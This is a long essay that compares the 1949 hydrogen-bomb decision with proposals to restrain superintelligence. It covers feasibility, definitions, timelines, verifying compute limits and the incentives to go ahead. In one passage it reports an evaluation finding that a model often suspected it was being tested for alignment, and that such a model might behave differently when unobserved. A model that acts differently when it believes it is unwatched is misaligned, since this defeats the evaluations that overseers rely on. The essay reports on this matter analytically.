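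Predictions of whether and when the weapon could be built varied much more. Teller wrote in 1944 that it would become feasible relatively soon after the first fission bomb. A year later Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, thought it "couldn't happen in our time". A conference there in 1946 concluded that a Super would probably work, and in 1947 Oppenheimer expected a full analysis between 1952 and 1967. Bradbury called "feasible" a weasel word because it covered everything from laboratory experiments to an actual bomb, and only building one would settle the question.

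The General Advisory Committee put the chance of a weapon within five years at better than even but declined to give a probability for any particular design. Its members said that reactors first had to produce tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, theorists had to reduce very large uncertainties, engineers had to build the promising designs, and tests had to show whether the fuel would ignite. They warned that no experiment short of a full test would add much confidence, and that it might take many tests to find a workable model or establish that there was none.

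In the memorandum that the State Department later published, the Commission told Truman that the Super had a better than even chance of working, that success was not certain, and that development would probably take at least three years. Strauss, who wanted the weapon, also put the chance at better than 50–50. Both sides of the debate over building the Super therefore gave it similar odds of working. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York disagreed, writing in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's estimate could hardly have been more positive given the state of the technology.

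### Why the design was doubtful

Deuterium nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which takes a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. The "classical Super" was to use a fission bomb to ignite one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium. Fusion there would heat the next stretch of fuel until it fused too, and so on down the cylinder. For this to work, each stretch had to produce heat faster than it lost it.

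The fuel lost energy mainly to radiation. In very hot fuel, fast electrons collide with particles of light and give them energy. The energy of the radiation in a given volume grows as the fourth power of its temperature. Doubling the temperature of both fuel and radiation roughly doubles the fuel's own heat energy but multiplies the radiation's energy by 16. If fuel and radiation reach the same temperature, the radiation takes most of the energy and the fuel stays too cool to burn.

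Teller had raised this objection when Fermi first suggested the idea, probably in 1941. The National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) summarises a statement in which Teller recalled that by the summer of 1942 he thought he had a way round the problem. The fuel might burn so quickly that its temperature would rise faster than the radiation's, in a design physicists came to call the "runaway Super". By February 1944 scientists at Los Alamos feared that the deuterium would lose heat too quickly after all.

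Their remedy was tritium, which fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature. A mixture of the two could ignite the rest of the deuterium. But tritium hardly exists in nature, and reactors had to make it with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs.

Nobody in 1949 could check whether the design would work, because the calculation was too big for any existing computer. Bethe recalled in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, that Los Alamos planned a full calculation in September 1948 and had nearly finished the mathematics by December 1949. Truman made both his decisions between then and mid-1952, when an adequate computer first became available.

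In 1950 Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett worked through part of the problem without a fast computer and found that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller's group had estimated. That summer Fermi and Ulam found that pure deuterium would probably not keep burning even if ignited. Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) concluded that, barring surprises from the full calculation, "every important point" of the 1946 programme had been wrong. The problems arose in a part of the design that the experts had thought was under control. Igniting the mixture of deuterium and tritium had seemed the hardest step, but it worked in a test in May 1951.

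Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) states that in August of that year it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Truman had secretly ordered production five months earlier.

### What changed in 1951

The solution was to compress the fuel. Ulam had been looking for a way to use the material in fission bombs more efficiently, and suggested using the energy of one fission bomb to compress something else. In March 1951 he and Teller wrote a joint report proposing to compress fusion fuel this way, using radiation from the fission bomb.

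Compression helps because the radiation energy in a given volume depends on the temperature, not on the amount of fuel. At ten times the density, the same volume holds ten times as much fuel and can release ten times as much energy, but filling it with radiation at a given temperature takes no more energy than before. The nuclei also collide more often, so the fuel burns faster. With enough compression, the fuel could burn even at the same temperature as the radiation, so the heat loss that had kept the classical Super from working no longer mattered much.

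Bethe found the Teller-Ulam idea about as surprising as physicists had found the discovery of fission. In his 1952 memorandum he traced it to a series of accidents, including the choice of one test device over two alternatives, and doubted that harder work would have brought it sooner. Teller replied that August that the programme had been much too slow throughout. Neither man was neutral, since Bethe was defending Los Alamos and Teller had left it after a quarrel. But even Teller, who later claimed to have had the answer before he and Ulam wrote their report, dated it no earlier than December 1950, so nobody had it when the committee met.

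The committee's five-year estimate proved accurate. Mike exploded three years and two days after the members signed their report, and the Bravo test of a design that aircraft could carry also fell within the five years. But no member had foreseen the design that worked, which was invented after the one they knew about had failed. Bethe called such events miracles and feared that officials would learn to count on them. Someone may therefore be right that present methods cannot produce superintelligence and still be wrong about when it will arrive, though the lucky invention behind the hydrogen bomb is no reason to expect another.

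### "Technically sweet"

Once a good design existed, the advisers' opposition ended. The committee met in Princeton in June 1951, and everyone there supported rapid work on the new idea. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer explained that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the members had known what they learned by early 1951. Bethe quotes a stronger remark from the same testimony, that the members "would never have opposed the development" if the new design had been proposed in 1949.

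This supports the view that the advice rested on feasibility. The committee also wrote in its report that its reasons for refusing to give the Super high priority came "in large part" from the weapon's technical nature. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950. Even Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, later blamed Truman for telling the world that America would build a hydrogen bomb when nobody knew how.

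On the other reading, the moral objection did not depend on the design. The majority annex is mainly about the slaughter of civilians, the possible global effects of radioactivity and the bomb's unlimited destructive power, all of which get worse if the bomb works well. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the weapon was evil "in any light". The advisers also thought, when they objected to the bomb, that it was more likely than not to succeed.

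Oppenheimer's testimony under cross-examination doesn't settle the matter. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which a lawyer asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme. He answered, "No. It opposed the program." But he also said that the members had told the Commission that theirs "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition", which is hard to reconcile with a signed statement that nobody should ever produce the weapon. He was defending his loyalty before people who found his opposition suspicious, so a technical explanation was safer to give.

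The advisers probably had two objections. The committee as a whole opposed a crash programme largely because of the state of the technology, and in the annexes its members opposed the weapon because of what it would do. The 1951 design answered only the technical objection, yet the advisers stopped pressing the moral one. They may not have given it up, since by then the president had decided and the country was at war in Korea. But anyone who cites them as a model of lasting refusal has to explain why they were no longer pressing it in June 1951. If the moral case against superintelligence also depends on its being far off or hard to build, that case may not last once someone finds a good design.

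In 1949, doubts about the hydrogen bomb's feasibility were a reason for restraint, because an all-out effort on a doubtful design would take scientists and reactors away from fission bombs. In the AI debate, however, people who doubt that superintelligence is near usually conclude that restraint is unnecessary.

### Where superintelligence would begin

Definitions of superintelligence fall into three kinds, and a ban would cover different things under each.

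| Definition | What a ban would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| By capability: much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | General systems above the human range | A system that surpasses every human at hacking or weapons design but is mediocre elsewhere |
| By training compute: any model trained with more than a set number of operations | All very large training runs, including harmless ones | Equally capable models that need less compute |
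| By effect: able to overthrow a government | Any system that could do it, however narrow its skills | A system that surpasses human experts in most fields but could not seize power |

The capability definition takes its wording from the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is close to the usual definition, but people can disagree about what counts as "much better" or "virtually all", and a developer may not find out that a model qualifies until after training it.

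Even narrower milestones are hard to measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", defined as an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it could use only one of them for coding. They had been using the time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. They said it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up the engineers, which is more practical but still requires someone to decide how large a speed-up counts.

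Compute is easy to count by comparison, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the model's capability. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms become about 3.2 times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a government banned training runs above L operations, developers could stay within the limit two years later and still train a model that would have needed 10L when the ban began. After four years, they could train one that would have needed 100L. The limit would have to fall by a factor of 3.2 each year to hold capability constant, and faster if AI sped up the research.

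Officials in 1949 defined the Super by its effect, explosive power. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also defines AI by its effect. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This definition identifies the danger more directly than the others, but whether a system meets it also depends on things outside the system, such as how well people have defended their computers and institutions. Nor could anyone confirm that a system meets it by having the system try to overthrow the government.

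The hydrogen bomb had a milder version of the same problem. The advisers wanted boosters, which burn some fusion fuel, so a ban on all fusion in weapons would have gone further than they recommended. A ban by yield would have needed a threshold, and the yields of fission bombs were rising toward those expected of hydrogen bombs. The 500-kiloton fission bomb of 1952 was about 33 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and Bethe thought a one-megaton version was entirely feasible. York's definition, a small fission explosion that ignites a fusion explosion of any size, draws a much clearer line, but it describes a design invented in 1951, so nobody could have written it with confidence in 1949. Nobody now has an equivalent description of how superintelligence would work.

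### How far away it is

In 1949 supporters and opponents of the Super gave Truman nearly the same odds of success. Forecasters of advanced AI disagree much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

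Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives even later median dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation: 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. Both dates assume that this happens this century.

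The choice of milestone explains only part of this spread. The institute's panel gave the latest dates, even though its standard is lower, occupation by occupation, than surpassing every human expert. The panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds, so some members may have changed theirs since.

The 1949 odds of 50 per cent over five years convert roughly to 13 per cent a year if the chance is spread evenly (1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.13). Erdil's 20 per cent over the 25 months to the end of 2028 is about 10 per cent a year. Erdil was the more sceptical party to the November debate, yet his near-term odds are not far below those on which Truman acted. The US government made its decision in 1950 despite uncertainty of this size, which is no reason to put off a decision now.

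These forecasts are also conditional. The committee assumed a concerted effort when it gave its odds, and Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. Forecasts that assume no restraint are not evidence that the predicted outcome would occur despite restraint, yet people often quote them to argue that restraint is futile.

### How anyone would know

The Mike test showed that a hydrogen bomb could work. Five months earlier, Bethe had thought it impossible to predict whether the test would succeed. The explosion destroyed an island and was larger than the physicists had calculated. Nobody could dispute that fusion had occurred, but the device weighed about 80 tons, so the test did not establish that the United States had a usable weapon.

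An evaluation can similarly show that an AI model is able to do something, but it is much less reliable at showing that the model cannot or would not do it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Bomb designers did not have this problem, because whether a cylinder of deuterium burns does not depend on whether anyone is watching. A rule that forbids superintelligence until tests show it to be safe therefore relies on evidence with this weakness.

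### Limiting the inputs instead

Supporters of restraint have a good reply to the charge of vagueness, which is that a government can limit the inputs to a technology without defining the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that both nuclear weapons and advanced AI require finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading model needs large numbers of specialised chips, most of them in the United States and China. A limit on compute could work even if nobody agreed where superintelligence begins. This leaves open whether one country could check another's compliance.

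Klyman and Piliero don't expect much from copying nuclear controls. Inspectors can look for bomb-grade enrichment, but no comparable feature separates a harmful AI system from a useful one, and controls on chips do little once a developer has released a capable model. They recommend agreed rules of behaviour and risk assessments instead. Their objection matters less for superintelligence than for existing AI, since a ban is meant to stop anyone from training the model in the first place. But it means that a limit on training low enough to be safe would probably stop a good deal of harmless work.

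The history of the Super also suggests that a limit on a key input can fail if the design changes. In 1949 the obvious input to restrict was tritium, and the majority of the advisers came close to restricting it when they asked the Commission to make clear that its new reactors were not a step towards the bomb. They wanted the same reactors for boosters and other purposes, so the restriction would have applied more to the use of tritium than to its supply. Designers later turned to a solid fuel, lithium-6 deuteride, which produces tritium as it burns, so a tritium limit based on the classical Super would have controlled the wrong material. A compute limit could fail in the same way if someone finds a much more efficient way to train a model. Christiano's proposal that laboratories pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets addresses that gap, though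 algorithmic advances are harder to count than chips.

Vagueness about superintelligence doesn't defeat the case for restraint, provided its supporters choose an input to limit, accept that the limit will catch some harmless systems, and say how they would revise it. People arguing either side should specify exactly what they want a government to build or forbid, and how anyone would know when it had arrived. Their argument fails if the meaning of "superintelligence" changes partway through, for example if they use a forecast of when automated researchers will arrive as the date for a machine that could overthrow a government.

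## Whether a rival's secret work could be detected

A limit on tritium, chips or anything else restrains a rival only if other countries can tell whether it is complying. Fermi and Rabi addressed this in one sentence of the minority annex to the General Advisory Committee's report. They thought it "highly probable" that "available physical means" would reveal another country's hydrogen bomb programme at an advanced stage leading to a test, so the pledge they proposed might work even without inspectors.

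It is unclear whether they meant that other countries would notice the test itself or the work leading up to it. The difference matters because the events of 1949 were good evidence that the United States could detect a test but very little else.

### How the Soviet test of 1949 came to light

When a fission bomb explodes in the air, it turns to vapour, and the wind carries the radioactive remains for thousands of kilometres. Aircraft can collect them on filter paper. Fission products decay at different rates, so chemists can estimate from their proportions when the bomb exploded. They can also learn something about which materials it contained.

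The United States had no system for detecting a rival's secret work in April 1947, when Strauss joined the Atomic Energy Commission. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that he asked about it a week after his appointment and was surprised to hear that nobody had made any arrangements. That September the Army gave the job to its air force. An interim network was running by the spring of 1949, according to Burr (2009), an edited collection of declassified documents on the episode.

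On 3 September 1949 a weather plane made a routine flight from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found traces of radioactivity on its filters. It was the detection network's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The Air Force sent up more planes and warned the British, who took their own samples. The Navy had been secretly collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington, and found fission products in it. Two laboratories analysed the debris independently, and weather analysts traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The scientists concluded that the bomb had used plutonium. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it.

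When Fermi and Rabi wrote their annex, the physical means of detection they relied on had been in routine use for about six months and had succeeded once.

### Why a hydrogen bomb test was harder to hide

There was reason to expect that a hydrogen bomb would be even easier to detect than an atomic bomb. The committee believed that nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, so a secret programme would eventually have to carry out a conspicuous test. The explosion would also be much bigger. The Soviet bomb of 1949 released about 20 kilotons, and the American Mike test of 1952 was about 500 times as powerful.

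A large explosion also produces sound too low for people to hear, which instruments can detect from far away. Before Mike, acoustic stations had detected American tests from up to about 4,500 kilometres away. Physics Today's *Classified recordings of first fusion bomb test found* (2010) reports that special stations recorded Mike's sound wave halfway around the world. A country could bury a test to trap the fallout, and negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because such tests were hard to detect. But a multi-megaton underground explosion shakes the earth like a large earthquake.

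The network also detected the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test, "Joe 4", in August 1953. American scientists calculated its location from distant sensors, according to Patrick Space Force Base's *Vindication comes to scientist 60 years later*. Los Alamos found from the debris that the device had only one stage, as *The Soviets' "Joe-4" Bomb Makes its Mark* explains, so it did not use the Teller–Ulam design.

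York relied on this kind of detection when he argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could safely have held back. He thought it would have recognised the 1953 Soviet test at once as partly thermonuclear, started a crash programme, and had its own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, about when the Soviets tested theirs. A few months either way would not have mattered, because it usually takes several years to go from a first successful device to a large number of weapons. If York is right, the United States did not need to detect the Soviet programme before the 1953 test. His dates assume that American scientists would have found the Teller–Ulam design about as quickly as they did, but Bethe considered that discovery a lucky accident.

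### What stayed out of sight in 1949

American intelligence saw very little of the Soviet programme before its first test. In 1948 and 1949 it gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet fission bomb. As Burr recounts, CIA analysts repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. They had failed to use a good clue from the CIA's own agents, who had detailed information on a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that was making distilled calcium, which is used to produce uranium metal.

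After the test, officials made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet capabilities. In October the Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons as late as the end of 1951. Theoretical work was even harder to detect. By 1949 Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb seriously for some years, and Lawrence and Alvarez could only guess at this work.

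Secret production would have been harder to detect for some hydrogen bomb materials than for others. In the autumn of 1949 McMahon asked his staff to study how an international agency might control the bomb. The resulting report, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), consists largely of questions. Deuterium was the harder material to control, because anyone with water, power and fairly simple equipment could make it in small plants. Tritium was easier, since making it in quantity took a reactor and it had no known peaceful use outside the laboratory. A treaty could therefore treat putting lithium, its raw material, into a reactor as a violation. Half of any hidden stock of tritium would also decay in about 12 years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

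The staff also asked how inspectors would discover that a country had declared only part of its stockpile, but offered no answer. The problem grows as long as countries keep producing material. It was already serious for plutonium and uranium but much less so for tritium. The staff suggested that a control agreement might be easier to reach before anyone had a hydrogen bomb than after.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

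Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments might keep track of these chips. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and they have drafted a treaty to show what a halt would require. They note that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing those processors.

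Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of measurement, draws 700 watts. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, gives off a lot of heat and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. A government might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, which uses about as much power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all the smelters.

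A secret project could also be detected through the people it recruits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If many of them left their jobs at once and stopped publishing, a foreign intelligence service would probably notice.

Sources disagree about how well governments can control chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, an input that suppliers can deny to everyone else. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and predicts that Chinese companies will in time learn to make chips as good as Nvidia's. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* adds that within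 a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips that the controls were meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues themselves think that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. But this smuggling happened under export controls, which the United States imposed without China's agreement. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have agreed to help find the chips, though it might cheat.

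### What they cannot see

Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper with eight authors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Even a known data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one for customers (inference). Inspectors inside have a better chance of telling the difference, because with present methods chips have to exchange far more data during training than during inference.

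A finished model is the hardest thing to track because it is only a file of numbers, called weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive. Theft also saves a rival more work than it did in the nuclear case. By Burr's account, spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the country still had to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a bomb, and the Americans detected the test. Someone who steals a model's weights skips the training and needs only enough chips to run it.

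### The draft agreement's rules

Scher and colleagues' draft starts with what is visible, limiting training compute and the number of chips anyone may keep together without supervision.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | Above 10^22 FLOP, up to the limits above | Only with advance approval and monitoring |
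| Any training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban on new training starts slightly below the amount of compute used to train several well-known models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Countries that joined would have 120 days to find all their larger clusters and move or convert them into declared facilities. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inside, they could use cameras, measure power and data traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run in the monitored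 range.

The draft would also restrict research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. In 1950, McMahon's staff pointed out that the United Nations plan for atomic energy gave informants no physical protection.

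If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the inspection would need the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and both countries would go on using satellites and spies, but the site would remain uninspected.

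### What the thresholds mean in practice

Suppose that a group wants to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP with chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the rating of an H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed. Dividing the total number of operations by the number per second gives the time needed:

- With 16 chips, 10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.
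- With 100,000 chips, 10^24 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

Scher and colleagues get two years and 2.8 hours because they assume that the chips work at 50 per cent of their capacity and that less precise arithmetic doubles their speed. The table below gives both sets of times and the power the chips alone would draw.

| H100s | Time at 40 per cent | Time by Scher and colleagues' assumptions | Power for the chips | Could others find it, according to Scher and colleagues? |
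|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Hard |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Hard below about this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | 70 megawatts | Easy |

The largest site would draw more than 70 megawatts in practice, since cooling and other equipment also need power. If that extra load added 43 per cent, the total would pass 100 megawatts.

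The middle of the table is more worrying than either end. A group with 1,000 chips could break the limit in a month or less, in a building that uses no more electricity than many ordinary factories, and Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone would find it. A group with 16 chips would need years, and nobody could overlook 100,000 chips.

The largest site poses a different problem, because outsiders can see it but can't tell what it is being used for. A violation lasting seven hours would take up less than a thousandth of a year. The owner of a declared data centre could run permitted services the rest of the time, and the satellite pictures would look the same. Only people or devices inside could catch the violation.

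Detection would also have to be quick. York's late warning was good enough because a rival that had tested one bomb would still need time to build an arsenal. With AI there may be no such delay, since a developer can start running many copies of a new model on the chips that trained it as soon as training ends. Fermi and Rabi could rely on seeing the last step of a rival's programme, but monitoring under a superintelligence treaty would have to detect an earlier step.

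All this assumes that 10^24 FLOP is enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 80 years at 40 per cent utilisation, and even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. Other countries would have plenty of time to notice. The chances of detection are therefore fairly good if superintelligence needs a vast training run, but poor if it doesn't.

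### Which parts are ready

People who favour a treaty disagree about how much of this governments could do now. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Under their timetable, authorities would register every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters covered by the draft treaty would take two years.

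Scher and colleagues are less confident about checking what the chips do. Ideally the chips would report what they were running in a way their owner could not falsify. A 2024 study estimated that developing such mechanisms would take two to five years, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. Until the mechanisms exist, they want inspectors on site or the chips turned off.

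Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. A week earlier, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for an international effort "to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which suggests that they thought some of these tools were still missing.

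Auditors with full access could probably find out whether a known company was training a forbidden model, and known companies have most of the computing capacity. Auditors could not check a secret government project without first finding it. An agreement that begins with known companies could start soon, but it would give the least assurance against secret government projects, the kind of cheating that governments fear most.

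One of the draft's assumptions has also become less plausible. In August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about inference. Scher and colleagues warned that this might change, and that it was unclear how well anyone could monitor inference. If AI is behind the recent speed-up at Anthropic, as Lifland and colleagues believe, a data centre that only runs existing models can already do much of the research that the draft would forbid, so inspectors would need to do more than confirm that no training is going on.

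The history of fallout monitoring is mildly encouraging. Once American officials wanted a detection system, the United States went from having none to detecting a Soviet test in less than two and a half years. But its scientists already knew what to look for, and they could practise on American explosions.

### If the compute needed keeps falling

Better algorithms would weaken the limit on clusters as well as the limit on training. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's estimate. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to remain as strict. In the earlier example, a model that initially took 10^27 FLOP to train would need only 10^24 a little over six years later, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then train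 it in a month. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor those even if it were possible.

They reply that the fall results from people's research, so a treaty can slow it by banning that research. The officials running the agreement would also test models trained within the limits to see whether capability was still rising, and could lower the thresholds if it was.

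The reply makes sense, but it means that limits on chips, which inspectors were supposed to be able to count, work only as long as a ban on research holds. That ban is far harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that an effort to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. But much research on algorithms also takes a lot of computing power, as James Bradbury's objection to Aschenbrenner implies, so a limit on chips would slow hidden research too. It wouldn't prevent an advance that needs few experiments, and a single advance as large as the transformer would use up nearly two years of the margin.

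Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon, though they do not claim it would work forever. They think each year of delay weakens it, as more chips spread and algorithms improve. McMahon's staff had the same worry about hidden stockpiles in 1950.

Anyone who says that a rival's secret work could or could not be detected should therefore name the step that outsiders would see and say how much time would be left to respond. Advocates of restraint cannot use pictures of data centres as evidence that nobody is training a forbidden model inside them. Algorithms are invisible, but opponents who conclude from this that verification is hopeless should consider whether a cheat would also need a building full of chips.

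## Who profits from going ahead

Nobody could sell the hydrogen bomb, but the lack of a market did not produce restraint. Truman ordered the work to continue five months after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, and the people who had pressed for it had no profits at stake. A common reason for thinking that superintelligence will be harder to restrain is that the companies paying for expensive data centers expect to make their money back.

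Commerce matters to the analogy because it changes what happens when a government does nothing. In 1949 only the Atomic Energy Commission could legally own fissionable material, so Truman could have kept work on the hydrogen bomb at its existing slow pace by refusing to pay for more. Companies develop AI with their own and their investors' money, and they will continue unless a law or treaty stops them.

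### Who wanted the hydrogen bomb

The government was the only customer for the hydrogen bomb. From 1957 the Livermore laboratory studied whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours, but the work led to no commercial use.

Several institutions, including the Air Force, stood to gain from the hydrogen bomb. The Air Force had been a separate service only since 1947, and its main claim on the defence budget was its ability to bomb the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. In October 1949 admirals were telling Congress that this strategy was immoral and unlikely to work. A weapon that only large bombers could carry would help the Air Force in that dispute. On 14 October its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, told McMahon's committee that the military wanted the Super finished as soon as possible.

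The laboratories stood to gain work and staff. York recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Bradbury responded to the Soviet test by proposing a six-day week at Los Alamos and more theoretical physicists. At Berkeley, Lawrence and Alvarez hoped to build the reactors that would make tritium, though the advisers suggested giving the design work to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. York also lists the Berkeley chemist Wendell Latimer, LeBaron at the Defense Department and McMahon's staff chief, William Borden, among those who campaigned for the weapon. In *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official historians, Hewlett and Duncan, write of a "military-Congressional alliance".

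These interests explain who pushed for the Super better than they explain the decision. Acheson's view settled the matter, and his State Department would get neither money nor a mission from a bigger bomb. Even DuPont, the main industrial contractor, made no direct profit, since it built and ran the new reactors for a fee of one dollar.

The advisers' other recommendations also meant plenty of work for these institutions, and York says their endorsement of new plants helped bring about a substantial increase in the production of fissionable material. The prospect of this work won little support for restraint, because the Super's backers could have both the new plants and the Super.

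### What a kilogram of tritium cost

Going ahead also left less plutonium for other weapons, because tritium and plutonium are both made with neutrons from a reactor. A neutron absorbed by lithium-6 yields one atom of tritium (mass 3), while one absorbed by uranium-238 yields, after two radioactive decays, one atom of plutonium (mass 239). Each neutron can be used only once, so making a kilogram of tritium means forgoing 239/3 ≈ 80 kilograms of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, so a kilogram of tritium used up the neutrons for about 80/6.2 ≈ 13 bombs of that type.

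Tritium also had to be replenished, because about 5.5 per cent of it decays each year. Replacing a year's loss from one kilogram takes neutrons that could have made 4.4 kilograms of plutonium, about two-thirds of the amount needed for a bomb.

This idealised calculation assumes that a reactor can switch from one product to the other without wasting neutrons, and it leaves out the cost of extracting either. DuBridge's estimate that each Super would displace eight fission bombs gives a rough idea of how much tritium the advisers had in mind. If all eight were of the Nagasaki type and one was the Super's own trigger, the other seven would have used 43 kilograms of plutonium, equivalent to a little over half a kilogram of tritium.

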